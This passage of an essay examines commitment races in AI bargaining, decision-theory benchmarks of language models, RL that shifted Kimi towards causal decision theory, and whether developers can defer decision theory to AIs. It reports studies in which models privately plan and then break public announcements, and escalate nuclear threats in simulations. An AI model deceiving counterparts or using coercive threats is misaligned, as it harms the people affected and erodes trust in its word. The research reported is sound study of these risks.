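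If developers choose the prior, each has an incentive to pick one in which most counterparts back down, because that makes its own model bargain harder. The race would then be between developers. If the model chooses the prior after learning Bob's demand, its choice may be a response to that demand, which defeats the purpose. A public prior that everybody adopted before building their systems would avoid both problems, but people would have to agree on it using their current understanding of bargaining.

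A model might also find it hard to act on such a prior when it mattered. DiGiovanni points out that acting on everything one knows works well in the vast majority of decisions, so an agent would have strong habits to overcome, and its counterparts might not believe that it had overcome them. Some evidence suggests that larger language models are better at ordinary updating. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues asked models in separate conversations for their initial beliefs, for how well the evidence fitted each possibility, and for their revised beliefs. Larger models' revised beliefs were closer to what Bayes' theorem implies given their other answers. This doesn't rule out updateless choice, since an agent can revise its beliefs correctly and still keep to an earlier policy, but the result isn't evidence that models will come to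 act from an earlier prior on their own.

Soto and Demski disagree about how much theory can help. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Soto doubts that a general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones, since another agent might punish even an update about which beliefs to endorse. He would rather study the priors and environment that people actually have. Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes this kind of update, provided the resulting theory still gives fairly sensible results when somebody does. Soto's approach looks more practical for a language model, because researchers can examine the model's training text and test how it bargains.

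### Updating on computations only

A reader of Soto's essay proposed a simpler rule, under which an agent would act on whatever it works out by thinking but remain updateless about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which removes much of the pressure to commit before thinking. Vanessa Kosoy takes a similar position in the comments on Demski's essay, where she favours sticking to the prior about physics while learning about logic. The idea is attractive for a newly reflective model because it could use its full reasoning ability and would need an imagined prior only for facts about the world.

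The agent would lose if Omega offered its bet on a digit of pi. The reader accepted this loss, doubting that such situations would be common. If they were, the reader suggested, an agent could make a special commitment. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose that commitment before it had thought much, so it might choose badly.

Soto also questioned the line between computation and observation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no sharp boundary between truths of logic and meaning and truths that depend on experience. The reader didn't see the difficulty, since one can define an agent with a prior over possible universes and a channel through which it observes them, and count everything it calculates internally as computation. Another participant suggested testing whether unlimited computing power would settle a question. It would settle every mathematical question,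 but an agent would still have to look to find out which world it was in.

That test works reasonably well in principle, but pretraining makes it awkward to apply. A model takes in theorems and news reports the same way, so it may not know whether it worked something out or read it. The examples in the table suggest that the test also draws the wrong distinction.

| | Facts about the world | Results of computation |
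|---|---|---|
| General bargaining knowledge | How past strikes ended | Which deal the Nash solution selects |
| Counterpart-specific knowledge | A report that Bob has demanded 9 | What Bob's code will demand |

Under the proposal, the model acts freely on everything in the right-hand column, but the knowledge that can reduce its commitment power is in the bottom row. Suppose Alice already has Bob's code. If she runs it and finds that he will demand 9, she treats this as settled and takes 1. If she only reads a report of the demand, she acts on her prior, which may mean insisting on 5. So Bob would do better to let her run his code than to send her a message.

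Soto also objects that some agents may decline to follow the proposal and exploit those who do. Alice could safely give up this kind of exploitation if she were very sure that all other agents had done so, but agents with different priors may not reach that point together.

Drawing the line between the rows would fit the danger better. The model would act on general knowledge, however it had acquired it, and remain updateless only about what particular counterparts had demanded. It would have to recognise such demands among everything it had learned, and in acausal bargaining the two kinds of knowledge are hard to tell apart. But it would need an earlier prior for far fewer questions. If Soto is right that most deliberation is safe, a newly reflective model can think freely about nearly everything and needs special care mainly with the demands of agents it expects to meet.

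## What current language models show

Researchers have begun to test how accurately language models answer questions about decision theory, which theories their answers favour, and how they treat other agents. A model's stated views often predict its behaviour poorly, and very few of the tests let a model make a binding commitment.

### Knowing the theories

The Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench), which Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues first described in 2024, tests models on situations like Newcomb's problem, where an agent's choice is evidence of what a predictor or a copy of the agent does. The benchmark has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and the other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking only one box.

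*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly answers 98 per cent of 407 questions on decision theory, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing. So a model can know standard decision theory very well before anyone asks it to examine its own decision theory.

Cooper and colleagues also measure how closely models agree with experts about the quality of arguments on decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. Even the best models score well below the estimated ceiling. Models therefore seem better at working out what a theory recommends than at judging the arguments for it. A newly reflective model would need to judge those arguments well to choose a theory for itself.

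### What models say they favour

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) 100 times out of 100 when asked for the correct decision theory. FDT, like UDT, belongs to the LDT family.

An informal test from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, found a matching pattern. The models took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the Smoking Lesion, a puzzle in which a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer, so that smoking is a bad sign but does no harm. On the usual reading, EDT recommends one box and no smoking, while CDT recommends both boxes and smoking. FDT recommends the models' combination. ("Thirder" refers to a separate puzzle about probability.)

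This evidence doesn't show that current models would refuse Bob's demand for 9 units. DTBench scores attitudes as agreeing with EDT or CDT, and EDT and CDT agents that have learned Bob's demand both take the remaining 1 unit. Refusing requires updatelessness, which the benchmark doesn't yet measure. One of its developers said the team wants to add it but has other priorities. We also can't predict what a model would do from its naming FDT, because FDT's supporters haven't agreed on a solution for bargains in which both sides can commit.

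The answers may also reflect what the person asking seems to want. A commenter on the Kimi experiment pointed out that FDT is a niche topic, and that people who bring up such topics are usually fans of them. On this view, a model endorses FDT partly because the person asking probably favors it. The question in the 100 trials didn't mention FDT, but its wording could still have hinted at what kind of person was asking.

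### Training that favours causal decision theory

The Kimi experiment shows that later training can change such attitudes without anyone intending it. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well. Kimi's points come first in each cell.

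| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Kimi defects | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The experimenters wrote 32 versions of this dilemma. In one, two market stallholders each choose whether to keep their price or cut it. None of the versions used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the dilemma.

For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and scored each one by the average points it would earn against the other 15. They then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it scores 24/15, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training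 discourages cooperation and encourages defection.

The same thing happens with any mixture of answers. If all 16 agree, every answer's score equals the average and nothing changes, even though universal cooperation earns 1 point each and universal defection earns nothing. The procedure rewards an answer for doing well against the others while treating them as fixed, which is how a CDT agent treats its copy's choice. Kimi's average score therefore fell during training. One commenter saw this as a sign of a badly broken training method. Others replied that standard reinforcement learning does this whenever copies of a model affect each other's scores, and that the final version would still score higher than the original against any fixed opponent.

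Kimi learned to defect, as expected, but training also changed the views it expressed about decision theory. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely after training to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Another 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties, so the effect extended well beyond the trained task.

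Kimi's answers after training still depended on how the experimenters asked the question. Before training, it agreed in none of 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and after training it agreed in 18. But when the experimenters asked whether the LessWrong forum recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no all 20 times, before and after training. It seemed to reason its way to the forum's view that cooperation makes sense.

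*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* presents these results as a demonstration that the effect is possible. The experimenters chose a very simple environment so that the effect would be easy to observe, and they think AI companies are very unlikely to train models on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary multi-agent training might push models towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, but companies could do far more of it. They might also find it easy to train away any shift towards CDT. Nobody has a good estimate of the effect's size in commercial models.

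So far, stronger models have tended to favour CDT less. One of DTBench's developers took this as a sign that companies haven't yet done much of the relevant training. Companies can also reward a team of agents for its total score, which would favour cooperation because two cooperating copies earn 2 points between them, a mixed pair earns 1, and two defectors earn nothing.

Commenters disagreed about where such training would lead. One argued that commercial incentives would produce only Son-of-CDT. Another expected models to move towards UDT, FDT or EDT, because those are the main theories they have already learned that recommend cooperating with a twin. If the second commenter is right, the candidate theories come from pretraining, and later training determines which of them a model adopts.

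The Kimi experiment included no bargaining over a fixed demand. If the change carried over to such bargaining, it would weaken whatever resistance to greedy offers a model had inherited from human writing. The model could then begin to examine its decision theory already knowing a lot about commitment races and in the habit of treating other agents' choices as fixed.

### Commitments that rule out better deals

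The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, is testing how models reason about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off. DiGiovanni plans to look for models that endorse commitments incompatible with SPIs, including when a user asks for one. Other tests would check whether a model proposes an SPI where one would clearly help, and whether it looks into SPIs before a high-stakes commitment when it has the time and tools.

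This last test is the most relevant to when to commit, because it measures whether a model recognises that it should learn more before committing. A model could fail it despite knowing what an SPI is, so the plan includes a separate test of comprehension. For instance, a model given the definition might still misclassify an example, or be sure of an answer that experts dispute.

The tests would start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow and a rough standard for unambiguous failures. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes the testing so far as initial work, slowed by a staff shortage.

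As of April 2026, DiGiovanni reports anecdotally that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. This may not hold for later models. His observation fits the idea that pretraining helps most with subjects people have written about at length. But he expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how well results from current models will apply to future ones.

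*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to give models a surrogate goal, the kind of SPI that draws threats away from what an AI's owner cares about. An agent with the intended goal would respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to a threat to spend the money on hurting its owner. The paper compared four methods based on prompting, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and scaffolding (software that manages the model's inputs and outputs). Scaffolding did best, and simple prompting did worst.

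A surrogate goal works only if those two responses match. If telling a model how to respond works poorly, a newly reflective model that merely decides to adopt a surrogate goal may also fail to make them match.

### Promises in simple games

In one-shot dilemmas, models often act less cooperatively than their support for FDT might suggest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and all of them defected throughout, mostly citing self-interest. FDT doesn't require cooperation with an opponent that reasons differently, so the models may not have been acting against their stated views. But the results do suggest that those views are a poor guide to how models ordinarily play.

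The story around a game also seems to matter. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the best action for the group in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2 per cent.

In the 379 Chicken scenarios, the 15 models chose what was best for the group 77 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemmas. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all scored above 90 per cent, but Grok 4.1 Fast scored 54 per cent and the small model Qwen3 8B scored 36 per cent. A high score means that a model usually avoids the crash. It would also give a counterpart a reason to commit to driving straight, if the counterpart could show that it had done so.

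Other studies let models announce what they will do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds in each of six games. When a model broke an announcement, it had usually planned to do so. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of the breaches already appeared in the private plan. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

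Some models also treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. This produced payoff gaps in the first round that lasted through all ten. A model that keeps its word when the other doesn't has in effect committed itself without getting anything in return.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), experimenters assigned each agent a public announcement and then let it act, so that every model had the same opportunities to gain by breaking its word. Leading models readily broke these promises out of self-interest. Since the models hadn't chosen the promises and faced no penalty, this is weaker evidence about their honesty than the private plans are. It does suggest that Alice shouldn't treat a model's bare announcement of a demand as a commitment.

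*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from different developers in games that include Chicken and a version of the pie game with 100 tokens. Its results give only partial support to the idea that models trained on much the same texts will share some conventions. This weakens the hope that similar training will make early commitments compatible, because two models can reason equally competitively and still make demands that add up to more than the pie.

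### Threats in simulated crises

Project Kahn, a simulation of nuclear crises, gives the most detailed record of models threatening each other. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players publicly signalled what they intended to do and privately chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

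Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of its games, Gemini in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. The models didn't always do what they had signalled. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which built up trust. At middle levels, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time.

Threats seldom worked. The opponent backed off after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from signals to actual use. The successes came from models that had already shown they would follow through. No model chose any of the eight concession actions, even when it was losing badly.

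This does not clearly contradict Kokotajlo's assumption that counterparts give in, because he was describing irrevocable commitments and these models could only signal. An opponent that stood firm may have been refusing on principle to reward threats, or may have doubted that the threat was final, and the simulation's results don't show which. The instructions may also have encouraged defiance, since the models were playing national leaders, one of them with a taste for risk, in scenarios where backing down could be disastrous.

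Behaviour changed sharply under time pressure. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended scenarios and lost every game against another model. In scenarios with a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games, partly by escalating suddenly against opponents that had learned to expect restraint. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a model that looks patient in a test without a deadline might not stay patient when a rival seems about to commit.

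*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in a repeated game where each side may fear an attack and strike first. When the players knew which round would be the last, conflict broke out in every game. This resembles the centipede game. Having more than two players raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. In the basic version, which had no known end, the models sometimes argued for striking first as a precaution and sometimes for keeping the peace.

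### Giving a model something to bind itself with

Tewolde and colleagues did let models make binding agreements. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

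Contracts of this general kind were among the most effective ways of getting capable models to cooperate, as was mediation, in which players can hand their decisions to a third party whose rules are public. Cobben and colleagues also found that mediation worked best among the changes they tried, which improved results by up to 31 per cent. Models can evidently use a binding device well when somebody offers it to all of them on the same terms, but in a commitment race each agent can bind itself alone.

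A language model could commit itself by delegating to another agent with fixed instructions that others can inspect. Researchers could let two models play the pie game with this option, each choosing whether to lock in a demand for 6 units or wait. If the models choose independently and a model that waits gives in to one that has committed, the results could be compared with the 20 per cent rate of early commitment in the symmetric equilibrium.

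Researchers could also repeat the Copenhagen experiment with language models. Many of the students needed practice before they openly refused to look at the other player's demand. A model that has read about commitment races and can apply what it has read should refuse from the start.

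## Whether the choice of timing can be left to the model

Developers could build a capable model that shares their goals and let it decide when to bind itself, and to what. The model would know far more about bargaining than they do, so this looks like an easy way to avoid committing in ignorance. But it is hard to leave the question entirely open. Training shifted Kimi's decision theory as a side effect, so the model would still start out with tendencies its developers didn't choose.

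### Why an AI might not repair its own decision theory

In an online discussion in 2026, one participant asked why the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had put so much early effort into decision theory. The institute expected somebody to build a "seed AI" that would examine its many flawed parts and replace them with better ones. Its researchers had noticed that some decision theories make an agent exploitable. The participant saw no reason why the seed AI wouldn't notice this too, find a better theory and adopt it before anyone could extort anything from it.

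Yudkowsky answered that decision theory has several fixed points where self-improvement can stop. A CDT agent that improves itself ends up with Son-of-CDT and never reaches FDT. He said that becoming more competent may not give an AI the decision theory its developers wanted, just as it doesn't give the AI the goals they wanted. An agent repairs only what it regards as a fault, and a CDT agent doesn't regard its weakness in bargaining as one.

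Another participant thought decision theories are probably more like values than factual beliefs, so very intelligent agents need not end up with the same one. A third called this extremely unlikely and asked whether it meant that greater intelligence wouldn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their copies. The reply was that CDT agents would turn themselves into agents that cooperate with copies, but these would still differ from what EDT agents turn themselves into. Someone else added that the CDT agent's successor would cooperate only with copies whose actions the self-modification could causally affect, so it wouldn't trade with a copy too far away for any signal to reach.

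The dissenter accepted that convergence would be incomplete but said the same is true of beliefs. Agents with different priors tend to agree once they have seen enough evidence, but an agent that gives something a probability of zero never comes to believe it. Priors therefore converge only within classes. The dissenter guessed that all real minds will fall into one class for both priors and decision theories, but admitted that nobody has studied this.

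Even if that guess is right, it may not help Alice and Bob. Agents that all cooperate with their copies can still disagree about how to divide a pie with a stranger. Alice and Bob would also have to converge before they met, and a commitment race gives them a reason to stop thinking early.

The participant who compared decision theories to values also suggested making AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such an AI would avoid actions that depend on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and would help people work out which theory they endorse. This would work for many decisions, but there may be no neutral action in a bargain. If Bob has demanded 9 units, refusing and taking the remaining 1 rely on different views of decision theory. Asking for more time isn't neutral either if Bob is still deciding what to demand.

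### Good philosophy and subtle errors

Wei Dai would like the AI to solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy. Any theory people devise might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, perhaps in how quickly or cleverly it makes commitments. Dai therefore thinks it could be dangerous to use a superhuman amount of computation on anything except philosophy, at least until the AI concludes from its philosophical work that it should do something else. On this view, the AI should delay bargaining until it has thought about how to do it.

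Dai also sees a serious risk that the AI will do the philosophy badly. Dai worries less about crude mistakes, such as settling on CDT, than about subtle ones, such as simulating a counterpart for too long. Developers would struggle to catch subtle mistakes because they don't know the right answer themselves.

In 2012, Yudkowsky argued against handing over such questions. He thought people who had no idea how to solve a philosophical problem were very unlikely to know that a computation would give the right answer. Such problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would answer them, and the procedure itself would probably need little computing power. He asked readers to imagine a programmer who claims to have a program that will solve free will after a thousand years of processor time.

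In 2018 he gave developers a more practical rule, that they should understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the one they build. He would trust a programmer who understands quicksort but chooses the simpler mergesort because it is easier to debug. He would have less trust in one who chose mergesort because it was the best algorithm they could grasp. By this rule, developers could build a limited CDT system but should know enough about LDT to see which thoughts that system must avoid.

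The 2012 argument is weaker against language models because they learn ways of arguing from human texts instead of following a procedure for philosophy written by their developers. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no contact with the physical world, so AIs could do it quickly. Superintelligent AIs could invent schemes for producing philosophically competent AIs. And people know some philosophy, so an AI can plausibly imitate whatever lets them know it. In one of the essay's scenarios, AIs much like today's but better make competent philosophical decisions without answering every question.

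Speed would help Alice if she could do years of philosophy before she met Bob. It would help less in acausal bargaining, where the thinking itself could weaken her position. The other two reasons concern what AIs could eventually achieve, and a model might make a binding commitment long before then.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to do philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it. Advanced AIs will probably gain the ability by default, so the disposition is the bigger concern. Some of this philosophy, especially in ethics, may have no objectively correct method, so teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. Carlsmith mentions decision theory as a subject where the wrong approach could be catastrophic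 in conflicts and negotiations.

Even so, Carlsmith thinks developers only need to take the next few steps well. They don't need to answer these questions now, or even be confident about how someone would answer them. Many philosophical mistakes do no lasting damage, and an AI that isn't trying to escape control can often ask people when it is unsure. In discussing manipulation, Carlsmith describes cases where asking fails because people can't understand the situation, there is too little time, or the way the AI phrases the question determines the answer. Lack of time is the obvious difficulty in a commitment race. Developers could reduce it by having the model ask about its general policy well before it meets a counterpart.

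### Soto's regress

Soto's argument suggests that something always gets fixed early, even when developers defer the choice of timing to the model. Suppose Alice wants to learn as much as she can while keeping her commitment power. The obvious plan is to learn everything first and then decide which facts to act on.

Alice needs some procedure for making that decision. Suppose its result depends on what she has learned. When she reads that Bob has demanded 9, she follows the procedure and acts on that information, because ignoring it would leave her with nothing. Bob can foresee this, so he demands 9. Now suppose the procedure is to ignore demands whatever she has learned. She keeps her commitment power, but only because she bound herself to a rule before she had the information. She could add a second procedure to choose between the two, but its result would also either depend on what she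 had learned or not.

A reader suggested designing software that no information could harm, for instance by isolating dangerous knowledge from the rest of the system. Soto replied that all such designs amount to "cognitive sandboxes", and that deciding what goes into the sandbox raises the same problem. He thinks only a completely updateless agent could be immune to all harmful information, and such an agent would be stuck with any errors in its prior. Agents also can't escape the problem by using the correct decision theory to pick the best outcome, since they may disagree about which theory is correct and which outcome is best.

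Soto's argument shows that Alice can't avoid fixing something early, but she might need to fix very little. In the pie game, she might only need a rule that her demand must not depend on Bob's. Soto accepts that the problem may be solvable for the priors that real AIs will have, even though no solution works for every possible prior. He mentions unpublished results by a researcher known as Diffractor, which suggest that good updateless policies aren't very hard to compute. Diffractor assumes that the agent's environment contains few facts it would be better off not learning.

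He also thinks that a superintelligence's decision theory could be largely "up for grabs", because different training or a different history could lead to a different theory. Developers who left the choice to the model would then be leaving it partly to accidents of training. Soto suggests that if developers saw a young AGI about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it things that are almost certainly safe to know, such as how safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) work.

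### Attitudes that nobody corrects later

DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that some of what an AI needs to decide well is hard to correct afterwards. He imagines two copies of an AI that is as capable as possible wherever objective feedback exists and has already made the world safe from extinction. They wonder what to do about acausal trade. One proposes doing whatever is best according to the most reasonable decision theory and beliefs, and the other asks what "reasonable" means. They consider asking more copies to reflect on this, then realise that they are the copies somebody already asked. Finally they decide to look up what their developers thought and idealise it, but they don't know what would count as idealising.

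DiGiovanni calls the story a caricature. He uses it to illustrate "wisdom concepts", which help define what a catastrophic mistake is. No clear objective test can settle these concepts, which include what makes a belief rational, how to allow for possibilities one hasn't thought of, and what it means to make a decision. An AI could score perfectly wherever people can check its answers and still hold attitudes to these concepts that its developers would reject on reflection. The developers could learn little about those attitudes from the fact that it hasn't tried to seize power.

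Such attitudes can survive because an AI judges later arguments by its existing standards and passes them on when it helps design a successor. DiGiovanni therefore thinks the first AIs that people defer to need the right initial attitudes. Otherwise, deferring everything to them could lead to bad decisions based on flawed attitudes.

In one of his examples, Alice fears a fight with Bob and has never heard of Yudkowsky's refusal rule, so she binds herself to accept any offer above 20 per cent. In the pie game, Bob can then give her just over 2 units and keep almost 8. If she had known the rule, she would have accepted such an offer with a probability just under 5/8, and Bob would have done better by offering 5. Her mistake loses her nearly 3 units, but it would not be visible in the bargain, because both sides keep their word and nobody fights.

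Even a commitment that allows for later learning can go wrong like this. Suppose an AI promises to do whatever a maximally wise version of its original self would have wanted, and defines that version as keeping its current ideas about which possibilities exist and how to set priors. If the AI later concludes that priors are the wrong way to think about belief, its promise still commits it to using them.

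DiGiovanni leaves open how much of this people need to resolve before they defer. The argument is strongest for decisions an AI can't reverse. If a model with a poor understanding of rational belief can still change its mind before it commits, developers have time to notice the problem.

### What each choice asks of developers

DiGiovanni prefers to leave bargaining strategy to smarter AIs once safeguards such as SPIs are in place. This is consistent with the 2025 argument if the AIs decide how much to demand while people focus on the few things that would be hard to undo.

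The safeguards also depend on contested concepts. Unless Bob can read Alice's code, he has to judge whether she is bargaining as she would have if he had stayed out of an SPI, and they may disagree about how to judge that. DiGiovanni also warns that the people supervising the AIs might themselves lock in commitments that rule out SPIs, so keeping a person in charge doesn't remove the danger.

Developers have roughly three options.

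| | Deferral | Early narrow commitment | Early full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers settle | How the model reasons about beliefs, decisions and fairness | One restriction and its exceptions | The demand, the fair share and the response to every counterpart |
| What the model settles later | When to commit, and to what | The demand and the fair share | Nothing important |
| What counterparts must believe | That the model won't simply adapt to them | That the restriction will hold | That the whole policy will hold |
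| How it can fail | The model reasons badly, or others exploit its delay | The restriction is badly designed or covers too little | The policy meets a case nobody foresaw |

To make a full commitment now, developers would need to know more about bargaining than under the other options. If they defer, they need to know less about bargaining but must be better able to shape and check a model's judgement. With a narrow commitment, they can concentrate on getting one mechanism right. Oesterheld and colleagues tried this by building surrogate goals into language models, and even there the method mattered a great deal.

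An example shows how good the model's judgement would have to be. Suppose Bob either is still deciding and can foresee how Alice will behave, or committed to 9 before he had heard of her, and that the two cases are equally likely. Alice does best to refuse 9 in the first case and take the remaining 1 in the second. When Bob demands 9, she correctly tells which case she is in with probability a. If he is still deciding, he expects 9(1 − a) from demanding 9, so he asks for 5 as long as a is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The table gives Alice's expected payoff when 5 is the fair share.

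| Alice's policy | Bob is still deciding | Bob has already committed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give in | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Always refuse 9 | 5 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Follow the refusal rule | 5 | 0.56 | 2.78 |
| Judge each case, right 90% of the time | 5 | 0.90 | 2.95 |
| Judge each case, right 40% of the time | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Good judgement earns Alice only 0.17 units more than a simple rule that her developers could have fixed in advance, while poor judgement earns her less than always giving in. Developers therefore lose little by settling this one question themselves. But the example assumes that everybody knows what is fair and that Bob can only be one of two types. Deferral helps more with questions such as what is fair and what types Bob could be, where developers have no good rule to write down.

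Waiting can lose opportunities even when nobody is making threats. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) challenges the common view that people should delay lasting agreements until they have learned and reflected much more. Some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so the two sides have to agree before they have had time to reflect.

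For example, suppose Alice and Bob are equally likely to end up controlling all 10 units, and each values n units at √n. If they leave it to chance, each expects 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58. If they agree beforehand to split the units equally, whoever wins, each gets √5, or about 2.24. Once Alice has won, she has no reason to agree to a split, because keeping everything is worth about 3.16 to her and Bob has nothing to offer in return.

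An updateless Alice might share anyway if she thought Bob would have done the same, much as she would pay Omega after the coin had landed. An Alice who follows CDT or EDT would share only under a binding agreement made in advance. Developers who want to leave the timing to a model therefore need to know something about how it makes decisions to tell what they would lose by letting it wait.
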